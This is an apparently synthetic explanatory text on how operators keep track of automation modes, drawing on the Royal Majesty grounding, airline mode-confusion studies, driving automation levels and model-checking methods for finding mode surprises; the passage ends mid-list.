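# Keeping Operators Aware of What Automation Is Doing: Modes, Plans, Override and Return to Manual Control

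## Modes, plans and situation awareness: the basic ideas

Aircraft, ships, cars, power stations and robots now do much of their own steering and regulating, while a person, the *operator*, stays responsible for the result. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a ship's officer, a plant operator or a supervisor of robots. Most such machines have several *automation modes*, states that differ in the automation's goals, its behaviour and its response to what the operator does. An autopilot, for example, may hold a compass course in one mode and follow a stored route in another. An operator with *mode awareness* knows which mode is active, what the automation does in it, what the operator still has to do, and what will change the mode. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Much of the early research came from airline cockpits, but one of the clearest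 cases comes from the sea.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June 1995, bound for Boston with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, ten miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The fullest account is the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

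The ship's autopilot was in its navigation mode, in which it steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind, current and sea. For that it needed the ship's position, which it took from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure the receiver's antenna cable came apart at its connection. The receiver then did what its makers had designed it to do without satellites: it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, using speed and compass heading. The satellite signal returned briefly and vanished for good at about 13:12. Dead reckoning takes no account of wind or current. For the next 33 hours an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off to the west-southwest, while the autopilot held the estimated position neatly on the track. (The NTSB speaks of more than 34 hours, which fits a count from departure.)

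The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second and showed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in small characters on a screen three inches high. It also flagged its output data as invalid and closed a switch meant for an external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. The autopilot came from another manufacturer, STN Atlas, whose engineers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields or a frozen position, and had not programmed the autopilot to check the flag. The map on the central console therefore did not visibly change and kept showing the ship on its track.

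Another safeguard, the autopilot's position alarm, also failed. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Earlier GPS dropouts had usually set off this alarm, and the officers had come to rely on it. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm could not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plotting did not check the receiver's accuracy. A second, independent radio receiver on board gave the correct position at the grounding site, but nobody had deliberately compared the two receivers' positions.

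Evidence was also available outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably a different buoy about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had because, as he testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The NTSB's statement of probable cause therefore included the officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's inaction, along with poor training and the design of the bridge system. Either better displays or a more suspicious officer using the existing ones would probably have prevented the accident.

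The accident illustrates most of the basic terms. The receiver's switch to dead reckoning was an *uncommanded mode change*, which is a mode change the automation makes that no operator has directly ordered. The officers' belief that satellites still fed the map was *mode confusion*, which means that an operator is wrong about which mode is active or how it works. An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. On the Royal Majesty it came at about 22:20, when the ship veered to port and then sharply to starboard, and the second officer, not knowing why, switched to manual steering. The confusion had by then lasted more than a day. A *silent failure* is a failure or limit of the automation that produces no warning. The NTSB used the word "silent" for this one, which is accurate for the console,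 although the receiver in the next room was chirping.

Mode confusion can occur without a mode change. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, shot down in 1983. Its pilots had probably not recognised that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode.

### What the operator has to know

*Situation awareness* is a wider idea, which Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who presented it to the NTSB in 1996, divides into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. People usually apply these levels to the outside world, such as traffic, weather or the state of a reactor. When a system is automated, the operator also has to keep track of the automation itself at all three levels.

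At the first level, the operator has to perceive the active mode, the data that feed it, and any sign that it has degraded. The Royal Majesty's officers failed at this level. They read coordinates off the GPS screen every hour without noticing the letters displayed with them, although they testified that they knew what the letters meant. The same letters had appeared during many short dropouts, and the NTSB suspected that the officers had learned to pay them little attention.

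Understanding, the second level, means knowing what the mode does and does not do. An officer would have needed to know that dead reckoning ignores the wind, and that an alarm comparing two dead-reckoned positions will not sound. The report found that the officers understood the symbols but lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning capability. These findings are compatible, because a person may know what an abbreviation stands for and not know which other equipment depends on it.

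Projection, the third level, means predicting what the automation will do next and where that will lead. The investigators calculated that the average wind, about 16 knots, could produce a current carrying the ship west-southwest at 0.32 knots, or about 8 miles in 24 hours, not counting the wind's push on the ship's tall sides. An officer who had noticed and understood the mode could have made a rough version of this calculation on the first afternoon.

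The second and third levels depend on a *mental model*, the operator's idea of how the automation works and behaves. An operator whose model is wrong can read every display correctly and still mispredict what the automation will do. The automation also holds data about the world and sometimes about the operator's aims. *Shared situation awareness* means that the operator's understanding matches the automation's data on the facts that both need for their parts of the task.

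Earl Wiener, who observed airline crews when automated flight control first came into service, found that pilots put these needs as three questions: what is the automation doing, why, and what will it do next? (A fourth, "How did I get here?", matters most after a surprise.) The answer to the first question is the mode and the present action. The answer to the second is the goal or input behind the action. An aircraft may be descending towards an altitude stored in the flight plan or at a rate the pilot has just dialled in, and the right response may differ. The answer to the third is the plan, including the next change of mode. On the Royal Majesty's console, an officer could find a wrong answer to the first question, no answer to the second, and, for the third, a map showing a convincing line to Boston.

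Barshi describes somebody who has to keep asking these questions as "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the machine and must be ready to intervene, whereas a person in the loop controls it directly. Barshi gives the example of a coffee maker that someone has to supervise through the night. The machine would have to show its current state, and the supervisor would have to know the order of the states well enough to predict each transition and notice if one failed to happen. The danger is that the supervisor stops following the process closely enough to intervene well, and so falls *out of the loop*.

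### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper mainly about industrial process plants, gives the classic explanation of how people end up monitoring automation. A designer regards operators as unreliable and wants to eliminate them. However, designers also make errors, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which in practice amount to monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

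Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and quickly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have lost this skill. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions and the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

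Knowledge deteriorates in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing right now, and this knowledge goes out of date more quickly. Operators of manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do so and has to act on minimal information.

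The operator's remaining task, monitoring, is harder than it looks. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", a fair description of the hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty twelve years later. A deeper difficulty is that the plant's owners ask the operator to check the decisions of a computer they installed because it decides better or faster than the operator does. At best the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

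Together, these steps imply that automating the easy work leaves people with the hard interventions while taking away the practice and current knowledge they need to intervene well. The most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

The steps on vigilance and manual control drew on experiments, while the worry about later generations was only a forecast. Some later evidence is consistent with the argument. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that operators with good previous experience detect disturbances faster than those without it, and that long periods of monitoring may reduce this advantage. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, cite studies in which air traffic controllers had lower situation awareness when monitoring traffic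 than when actively controlling it, even though they might rate their awareness the same in both roles. If that holds generally, asking operators whether they feel in touch with the system is a poor test of their situation awareness.

The Royal Majesty accident supports only half of the argument. The monitoring failed, but rusty ship handling played no part. The master had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer since 1971. Bainbridge also said that the strength of the argument depends on circumstances such as how fast the process changes and how cheaply it can stop. A plant that can shut itself down safely at low cost may never need a skilled rescue, but an aircraft in flight can't shut down safely.

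### The driver's duties at Level 2 and Level 3

In cars, people with no professional training face the same problem. The usual scale of driving automation, published by the engineering society SAE International, runs from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. In *Level 2*, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. The driver must notice and correct problems even if the car gives no warning. In *Level 3*, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

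That permission holds only within the mode's *operating conditions*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances it is designed for. When the car is about to leave these conditions or detects a fault it cannot handle, it issues a *takeover request*, a signal that the driver must resume control. The *time budget* is the time between that signal and when the automation can no longer handle the situation.

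In Bainbridge's terms, Level 2 gives the driver the watching task that people do badly. Level 3 removes most of the watching, but the driver must still take over suddenly, without knowing the current situation on the road. Barshi mentions Tesla drivers who slept while cruise control kept their distance and lane centring followed the curves. Some manufacturers now fit steering-wheel sensors to check for hands, or cameras that alert drivers who look away for more than a few seconds. A car that offers both levels adds the risk that a driver will mistake Level 2 for Level 3 and look away from a system that needs watching.

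At both levels the person and the car mostly use *traded control*, in which only one of them steers at a time. On the Royal Majesty, too, the autopilot steered until the second officer switched it off. In *shared control* the human and the automation act on the same control at once, as when a lane-keeping aid nudges the steering wheel in the driver's hands. Either arrangement needs an *override*, an operator's input that takes precedence over the automation, either for a moment or until the operator re-engages the automation.

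### The minimum requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has boiled much of this down to a short list. It opens the FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 text of the agency's Human Factors Design Standard. An automated system should:

- give users enough information to know its operating mode, intent, function and output;
- inform them when it fails or degrades;
- inform them if they manually select a potentially unsafe mode;
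- not interfere with manual work;
- allow manual override.

This rule uses "should", whereas a neighbouring rule, that automation must not remove the user from command, uses "shall". The standard applies to FAA staff and contractors, not to shipyards or carmakers. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) is a later edition for use throughout the agency, and Cardosi and colleagues drafted a replacement for its automation chapter in 2021. The five items still work as a checklist well outside air traffic control. The Royal Majesty met the last item, since the officers could have switched to manual steering at any time during those 33 hours, and one of them eventually did so without effort. But the bridge fell short on the first two items, so the override was useless because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

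A designer or an assessor can work through the list in a natural order. The first step is to list the modes and the transitions between them, because a mode missing from the inventory cannot be displayed. The displays of the active mode and of the automation's intent, meaning its plan, come next. Information also has to flow from the user to the system, since the FAA chapter notes that a system that warns of user errors may need information about what the user intends. The next question is how much the automation may do unattended, given the chapter's rule that users keep an active role at every level of automation. Override follows, and then the return of control, where warnings should come early enough to give the person time to adjust to the new workload. The chapter requires a test in a realistic environment with representative users before the system enters service.

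## Listing the modes and finding the changes that will confuse

A designer can list a machine's modes from its specification, before any screens are designed. The list alone does not show which modes people will confuse. An autopilot has too many combinations of settings for a designer to give them all equal attention, so it helps to know where trained operators have gone wrong before. The most detailed evidence comes from airline pilots around 1990, when computerised cockpits were still fairly new.

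### What airline pilots got wrong

A flight management system is a computer that stores the route and can fly the aircraft along it. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300 instruct it in two places. They can dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into one panel and press a button for the mode that will achieve it. They can also program the whole flight path on a keyboard with a small screen, and a mode called vertical navigation then follows the programmed climbs and descents. The system also changes mode without a command when it reaches a target or when the aircraft's speed leaves the safe range.

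Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots' troubles with this system in three ways. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Earl Wiener had already found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the type agreed that the automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods got similar ratings, but they also asked pilots to describe actual surprises.

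Vertical navigation caused the most trouble. In 38 reports pilots described problems with its logic, mostly because they could not picture the path the computer had calculated and so could not tell what it would do next. One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started its descent, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path.

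Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes. The usual cause was the mode that holds a fixed rate of climb or descent. If that rate pushes the airspeed out of range, the autopilot stops holding the rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed, so the rate can change sharply without any action by the pilots. There were also 54 reports about data entry, but many of these arose because the airline happened to have three slightly different software versions in service at the time, and they accepted different formats.

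These counts are a poor guide to how often each surprise happens, because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report were probably more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews training for the aircraft, over 15 sessions. The crews soon mastered the basics, but late in the training they still had the kinds of difficulty that experienced pilots had reported.

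In the last study, an experiment, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events and questions that Sarter and Woods had designed around the reported problems. Fourteen pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were just finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern.

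The pilots did much worse on rare events. When asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described pulling the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle. The autothrottle would have pushed the throttles forward again because the aircraft was still below 64 knots. The other four disconnected it straight away, although one did so only because he thought it was standard procedure. The pilots also had to say how they would get out of the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn. Three knew all three ways and seven knew none. Another seven gave at least one way that works and at least one that does not, such as pressing the approach button a second time.

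Experience helped with some of this. None of the six trainees knew what the autopilot does when a pilot asks for too steep a climb, but nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. Five of the trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to engage a mode that would use it, compared with two of the experienced pilots. Even pilots with long experience had gaps in their knowledge, and some had not been aware of them. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. If that is common, surveys understate the problem, because pilots can get by for years on the few modes they know well without noticing the gaps.

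The takeoff result should be treated with some care because the pilots described what they would do rather than doing it. Two suggested holding the levers back by hand, which might have worked. Still, later evidence points the same way. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain surprises caused by automation that was working properly, and analysed 178 questionnaires. 83% gave only acceptable explanations for an aircraft overshooting the radio beam that leads to the runway, which can also happen when a pilot is flying by hand. Only 49% did so for an autopilot that would not accept a new altitude while levelling off, and 21% for a programmed descent that missed its altitude restrictions. Neither flying hours nor the source of a pilot's automation training explained who did well. This makes it hard to blame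 the surprises on a few weak pilots, and suggests looking at the design.

### Changes that deserve a second look

Mode changes that the operator did not command are the obvious ones to mark on the list. A designer should include even those the operator wants, such as levelling off at the chosen altitude, because they also change what the operator's next input will do.

An input whose effect depends on the current mode can be worse. Sarter and Woods give the example of the Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Its autopilot had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by descending, and the autopilot ignores any programmed altitude limits. A pilot could select this mode by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, but could also activate it by pulling the speed knob in one particular mode, or just by choosing a lower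 altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot activated it in this last way without realising it. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Settings in different places can also interact. On the 737-300, a programmed descent would not begin unless the pilot had also dialled a lower altitude on the panel. A pilot who forgot this saw a correct program on the screen, but the aircraft stayed at its current altitude. Each setting worked as labelled, so a designer who reviews settings one by one will miss the problem.

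Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the feedback is weak. They also found that crews mostly noticed trouble from the aircraft's behavior rather than the displays, which can leave little time to recover. A designer can look for uncommanded changes and likely gaps in the mental model on paper, but can't judge the feedback until there is an interface.

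### Three modes in one car

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) found similar errors among 16 people driving a modified Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car had manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a second driver hidden in the back seat took over the controls. The participants all used adaptive cruise control regularly, and each drove for about 45 minutes after a briefing meant to resemble collecting a new car from a dealer.

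Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, a total of 11 times, although they had to keep them on. Three kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, where they did not need to, possibly by mistake. Three accidentally switched Level 2 off, six times in all, by pressing the brake or the accelerator. They could see afterwards that it was off, but not why. Drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was not available. Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request, but not after later ones. Two of these three had expected the car to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it went to manual.

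Whether a driver's hands are on the wheel is weak evidence of what the driver believes. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel, as if to test what the car would do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may have been experimenting or may have misunderstood the briefing, and they use "mode confusion" to include uncertainty about the driver's role. The confusion after takeover requests is better evidence because the drivers said what they had expected.

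The study involved only 16 people and less than an hour's driving, so it cannot show how common these errors are or whether they would fade with practice. It also had no comparison group with fewer modes, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Feldhütter and others in which people made more mode errors when the car alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when it offered only one of them.

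### Writing the list

A list of mode names is not much use. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots four things about each mode: what it controls, which data it uses, which targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches them or fails to. The same four make good headings for a designer's list. The list also needs the operator's duty in each mode and every event that starts or ends it. For the car in Gothenburg, the part about duties and changes would look like this:

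| Mode | Driver's duty | What starts it | What ends it | Mode that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Drive | End of any other mode | Starting Level 2 or Level 3 | The one started |
| Level 2 | Supervise, hands on the wheel | One button | The same button, the brake, or a long press on the accelerator | Manual |
| Level 2 without steering | Steer, and supervise the speed | The car loses sight of the lane markings | As for Level 2 | Manual |
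| Level 3 | Take over when asked | Holding two buttons, but only after the car offers the mode | Holding the two buttons | Manual |

The third row is easy to miss. Kim and colleagues describe a car with three modes, but when the car could not detect the lane markings, Level 2 kept controlling the speed but stopped steering. This changes the driver's duty, so it should count as a separate mode, and the car enters it without a command. The designer would also have to decide whether steering resumes automatically when the car detects the markings again.

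With hindsight, three of the problems on the road are visible in the table. Two of the ways out of Level 2 are pedal presses that drivers make all the time. (Whether the brake should switch the automation off altogether is a question about override.) Level 3 can start only in certain road and traffic conditions, which a driver cannot tell from the buttons. The last column is "manual" whatever the driver was using before. The table is also incomplete because, for safety, participants were told not to brake or steer during Level 3. The table for a production car must include what happens when a driver does either.

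### Running the machine and the operator side by side

A table like this describes a *state machine*, which is a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. It can be drawn as boxes joined by labelled arrows. It helps to draw a second diagram for the operator's mental model, which will usually be simpler and may contain arrows that the real machine lacks.

In the car, leaving Level 3 switches to manual, but two of the drivers thought it returned to the previous mode. If a driver who believes this starts Level 2, starts Level 3, gets a takeover request and holds the two buttons, the driver will think the car is in Level 2 when it is in manual, and may relax while nobody is steering.

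A careful reader might spot that one by eye. For anything bigger, there is a routine that does not depend on luck:

1. Draw the machine's states and every event that changes them, including events that no operator causes.
2. Draw the operator's mental model, using the same events.
3. Write down what it means for the two to agree.
4. Start both in their initial states. Apply each possible event to both at once, and note the pair of states that results.
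5. Do the same from every new pair, until no new pairs turn up.

Any pair that breaks the rule of agreement is a possible surprise, and the events that led to it are the scenario in which it could occur. A pair that no sequence of events can reach does not matter, however odd it looks. Programs called *model checkers* automate this search. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how to use one for this purpose in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), taking his example from an incident in a flight simulator.

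### A worked example: the climb that did not stop

The incident happened during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed a limit at which the autopilot would stop the climb. The autopilot could climb at a fixed rate (vertical speed mode) or at whatever rate kept the airspeed constant (airspeed mode). Near the target altitude, it switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the limit, since the levelling-off had begun. The autopilot's labels for the limit and the levelling-off mode, ALT and ALT CAP, are almost the same.

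At 4,000 feet the captain changed from vertical speed to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot went into levelling-off mode and disarmed the limit. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with no limit armed to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft climbed past that altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet with the altitude warning sounding.

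The remark was mistaken, because the limit had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. The letters ALT disappeared from one window of the display, but nobody can read a display and change their mind in a tenth of a second.

To model this, Rushby left out speeds, rates and altitudes and kept only the autopilot's mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold) and whether the limit is armed. Six events can change these. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press a button that switches the limit between armed and disarmed. The aircraft can come near the chosen altitude or reach it.

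When the aircraft comes near the altitude with the limit armed, the autopilot switches to levelling off and disarms the limit. When the aircraft reaches the altitude while levelling off, the autopilot switches to altitude hold. If the aircraft reaches the altitude with the limit still armed, the autopilot disarms the limit and goes straight to altitude hold. Selecting a mode by hand changes only the mode, not whether the limit is armed.

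The assumed pilot has a much simpler picture, in which the limit is either set or not set. The button sets or cancels it, and reaching the altitude clears it. Coming near the altitude changes nothing, because the pilot reasonably regards levelling off as part of how the limit works. The two pictures agree if the pilot believes the limit is set when it is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off, and only then, because those are the cases in which the autopilot will stop the climb.

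The search reaches a disagreement after three events:

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Limit armed? | Will the climb stop at the chosen altitude? | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No limit set |
| Pilot presses the limit button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Limit set |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Limit set |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Limit set** |

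The program found this sequence, which matches what happened in the simulator, in 0.24 seconds. Somebody with a pencil could find it in a few minutes and would also see that in the third row, all four of the pilot's possible actions lead to a disagreement, so the only safe choice during the few seconds of levelling off is to do nothing. Selecting airspeed has the same effect as selecting vertical speed. Selecting altitude hold stops the climb too early and leaves the pilot believing the limit is still in place when it has gone. Pressing the limit button to cancel the limit arms it again.

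The model allows some sequences that could not happen in flight, such as the aircraft reaching an altitude without first coming near it. These extra sequences can produce false alarms, which the analyst can discard, but they cannot hide a real disagreement. Rushby also says he does not know whether his rules match the real autopilot in every detail.

### Repairs that bring new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already studied the incident by hand, using a checklist of design features that tend to cause mode errors, such as mode changes without an explicit command. Their repair kept the limit armed until the aircraft had finished levelling off. When Rushby put this change into the model, the program found a new disagreement after only two events. If the pilot set the limit and then selected altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarmed the limit, but the pilot expected it to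 apply again once the climb resumed.

Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold only suspended the limit. The program then found another sequence. The pilot sets the limit, the aircraft begins to level off, and the pilot presses the button again to cancel. The pilot believes that there is no limit, but the aircraft goes on levelling off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button while levelling off, and the program found no disagreement in any of the seven states the combined model could reach.

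This is the best argument for an automatic search, because a program checks everything again after a repair, while an analyst who has just fixed one surprise is focused on that fix. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other aims of the system, but by Rushby's account they did not report the problem with altitude hold. Each run of Rushby's search took less than a quarter of a second, and he published the model files so anyone can repeat the steps.

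A model with seven states proves little about a whole cockpit, but Rushby points out that engineers routinely search models of computer hardware with tens of millions of states. Lüttgen and Carreno, in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, applied the technique to a flight guidance system as part of a NASA effort to find sources of mode confusion. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review the wider field in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. These methods are appealing because failures often come from combinations of conditions and actions that nobody thought to try.

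### When an interface is good enough

The search compares the machine with what an operator believes about it. A designer also has to decide how much the operator needs to know, because showing every internal state would bury the important ones. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann proposed a test for this in 2002. The analyst groups machine states that the operator can treat alike for the task. An interface and its training are adequate together if the operator can always tell which group the machine is in and which group it will enter after the next event.

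To check this, Degani and Heymann also run the machine and the user's model together. The combination must be free of three faults:

- **Error states.** The operator's model and display indicate one mode while the machine is in another. The last row of the altitude table is an error state, and so is the car in manual whose driver believes it is in Level 2.
- **Restricting states.** The operator can trigger a change that the model does not contain. A driver who does not know that a long press on the accelerator ends Level 2 is in this position.
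- **Augmenting states.** The model contains a change that the machine will not make. The 19 attempts to start Level 3 on the wrong stretch of road fit this description.

Suppose two machine states look the same to the operator, but in one state an action leads to a climb that stops, and in the other the same action leads to a climb that does not. Even a careful operator can then only guess the outcome. The designer can make the difference visible or remove it, but more training will not help if the operator has no way to see the difference. Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann found a case of this kind in an autopilot then in use.

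Their conditions also reveal a weakness in Rushby's last repair. He disabled the button during levelling off in both halves of the model, so the autopilot ignores it and the assumed pilot never presses it. A real pilot who doesn't know about this exception and presses the button to cancel the limit is in an augmenting state. The program reported no error because the analyst had, in effect, assumed that the pilot knew about the exception. It may be reasonable to teach pilots this, but someone has to add it to the manual.

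### The result depends on the assumed operator

Analysts cannot observe an operator's mental model directly. Training manuals describe a standard model that real operators may have forgotten or never read, while interviews reveal the models people actually hold, including each person's quirks. Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough because the aim is to find bad designs, not to describe any individual. If a plausible model leads to a surprise, some real operators will probably be surprised too, and the design should be re-examined. But a search that finds no surprises clears the design only for operators who think as the model assumes.

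In the car example, the analyst's findings depend on which model of the driver's expectations is used. Two of the drivers in Gothenburg expected to drop from Level 3 to Level 2, but drivers in an earlier survey by Kim and colleagues preferred to go from Level 3 straight to manual. An analyst who based the model on the survey would find nothing wrong with the car's rule, but would find a dangerous error state after modelling what those two drivers expected. It is sensible to run several models, including the one that a driver used to a different car would have.

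Analysts can also build human failings into the model. Rushby added an event in which the pilot's belief about the limit flips for no reason, as if the pilot had misremembered, and the program found many disagreements. He then added a light that shows when the limit is armed, and assumed that the pilot looks at it before every action. With both changes, no pilot action led to a surprise. That assumption is generous, given Woods and Sarter's finding that crews usually notice a problem from the aircraft's behaviour.

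Knowledge that people have but do not use is harder to model. Three of the 20 pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment understood what the autothrottle does during takeoff but did not apply that knowledge when they had to abandon a takeoff. A state machine representing what these pilots knew would have the correct transitions, so it would pass the check. The method also leaves out workload and divided attention, as Rushby acknowledges, so it can supplement trials with real operators but can't replace them.

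In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) try to generate the human half of the model instead of assuming it. They start with a driver simulated in ACT-R, a program that simulates human perception, thought and action in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm feeds the simulated driver different inputs, records the responses, and builds a small state machine that reproduces them. It then tests the state machine against the simulated driver with random input sequences and corrects it whenever their responses differ.

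Hajnorouzi and colleagues then treat driving as a game between the automation and the learned driver. They ask whether the automation has a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the learned driver does. If there is no such strategy, the designers must either refine the driver model or give the automation more actions to choose from. If there is one, they test it against the full ACT-R simulation.

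Hajnorouzi and colleagues look for automation that can cope with the driver's behaviour, whereas Rushby looks for the points at which the operator will misread the mode. Their method is at an early stage: they demonstrated it on a simplified driving scenario and had not yet used the step that feeds failures back into the learned model. It also still relies on assumptions about how the operator behaves, but these are built into ACT-R and its settings rather than a diagram drawn by the analyst.

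*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes a related method for translating models of human thinking into state machines that a standard model checker can read. The checks are still basic, such as whether the modelled person ever finishes the task and reaches the goal. If such translations become routine, an analyst could test a design against simulated operators who forget or get distracted, without inventing each lapse by hand. Someone would still have to compare the simulated operators with real ones.

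## Showing which mode is active

The list of modes determines what a display has to show, but operators may not look at the display. Those who do look may not know what the mode label requires them to do, or may trust the machine's behavior more than the label. Airline research has mostly measured whether pilots look at the display, while car research has mostly measured whether drivers understand it.

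### The flight mode annunciator

Airliners show their active modes on the *flight mode annunciator*, a strip of short labels along the top of the primary flight display. This is the screen in front of each pilot that also shows the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, reproduces a generic version from NASA's Langley Research Center. One column holds the modes that turn the aircraft and another the modes that make it climb or descend. Real aircraft usually add a column for the autothrottle. Engaged modes appear in green on the upper line. Armed modes, which will take over when some condition is met, appear in white below them. On the way to a landing, the strip might look like this:

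| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged (green) | HDG | ALT |
| Armed (white) | LAPPR | VAPPR |

This aircraft is holding a heading and an altitude until it meets the two radio beams that lead down to the runway. When it meets the first beam, LAPPR moves to the upper line, turns green and replaces HDG. On many airliners, a green box then surrounds the new label for about ten seconds. In its guidance, the FAA asks for an extra cue, such as boxing or flashing, whenever an armed mode engages. It also suggests a sound when the autopilot is working close to its limits, for example because of ice on the airframe, so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects.

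Pilots choose modes on a panel separate from the annunciator. Pressing a button on the panel only requests a mode, and the annunciator shows how the automation responded. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk on Boeing's research into mode awareness, Mumaw (2000) listed the distance between the panel and the annunciator as a concern. A pilot who checks only the button will not notice when the automation rejects a request or changes modes without a button press.

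In December 2007, the captain of a Boeing 737 reported that the autopilot had changed modes without either pilot noticing. The aircraft was turning onto a new heading when it hit another aircraft's wake, and the autopilot switched from heading mode to one that follows the pilot's movements of the control wheel. The pilots flew past the new heading and were about 70 degrees off course by the time a controller corrected them.

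### Do pilots look at it?

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put this to the test with 20 airline pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles for about an hour while a camera system recorded where they looked. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the results. Pilots had not looked at the new label within 20 seconds after:

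- 34% of the changes they had made themselves;
- 31% of the uncommanded changes they had reason to expect;
- 40% of the uncommanded changes they had less reason to expect.

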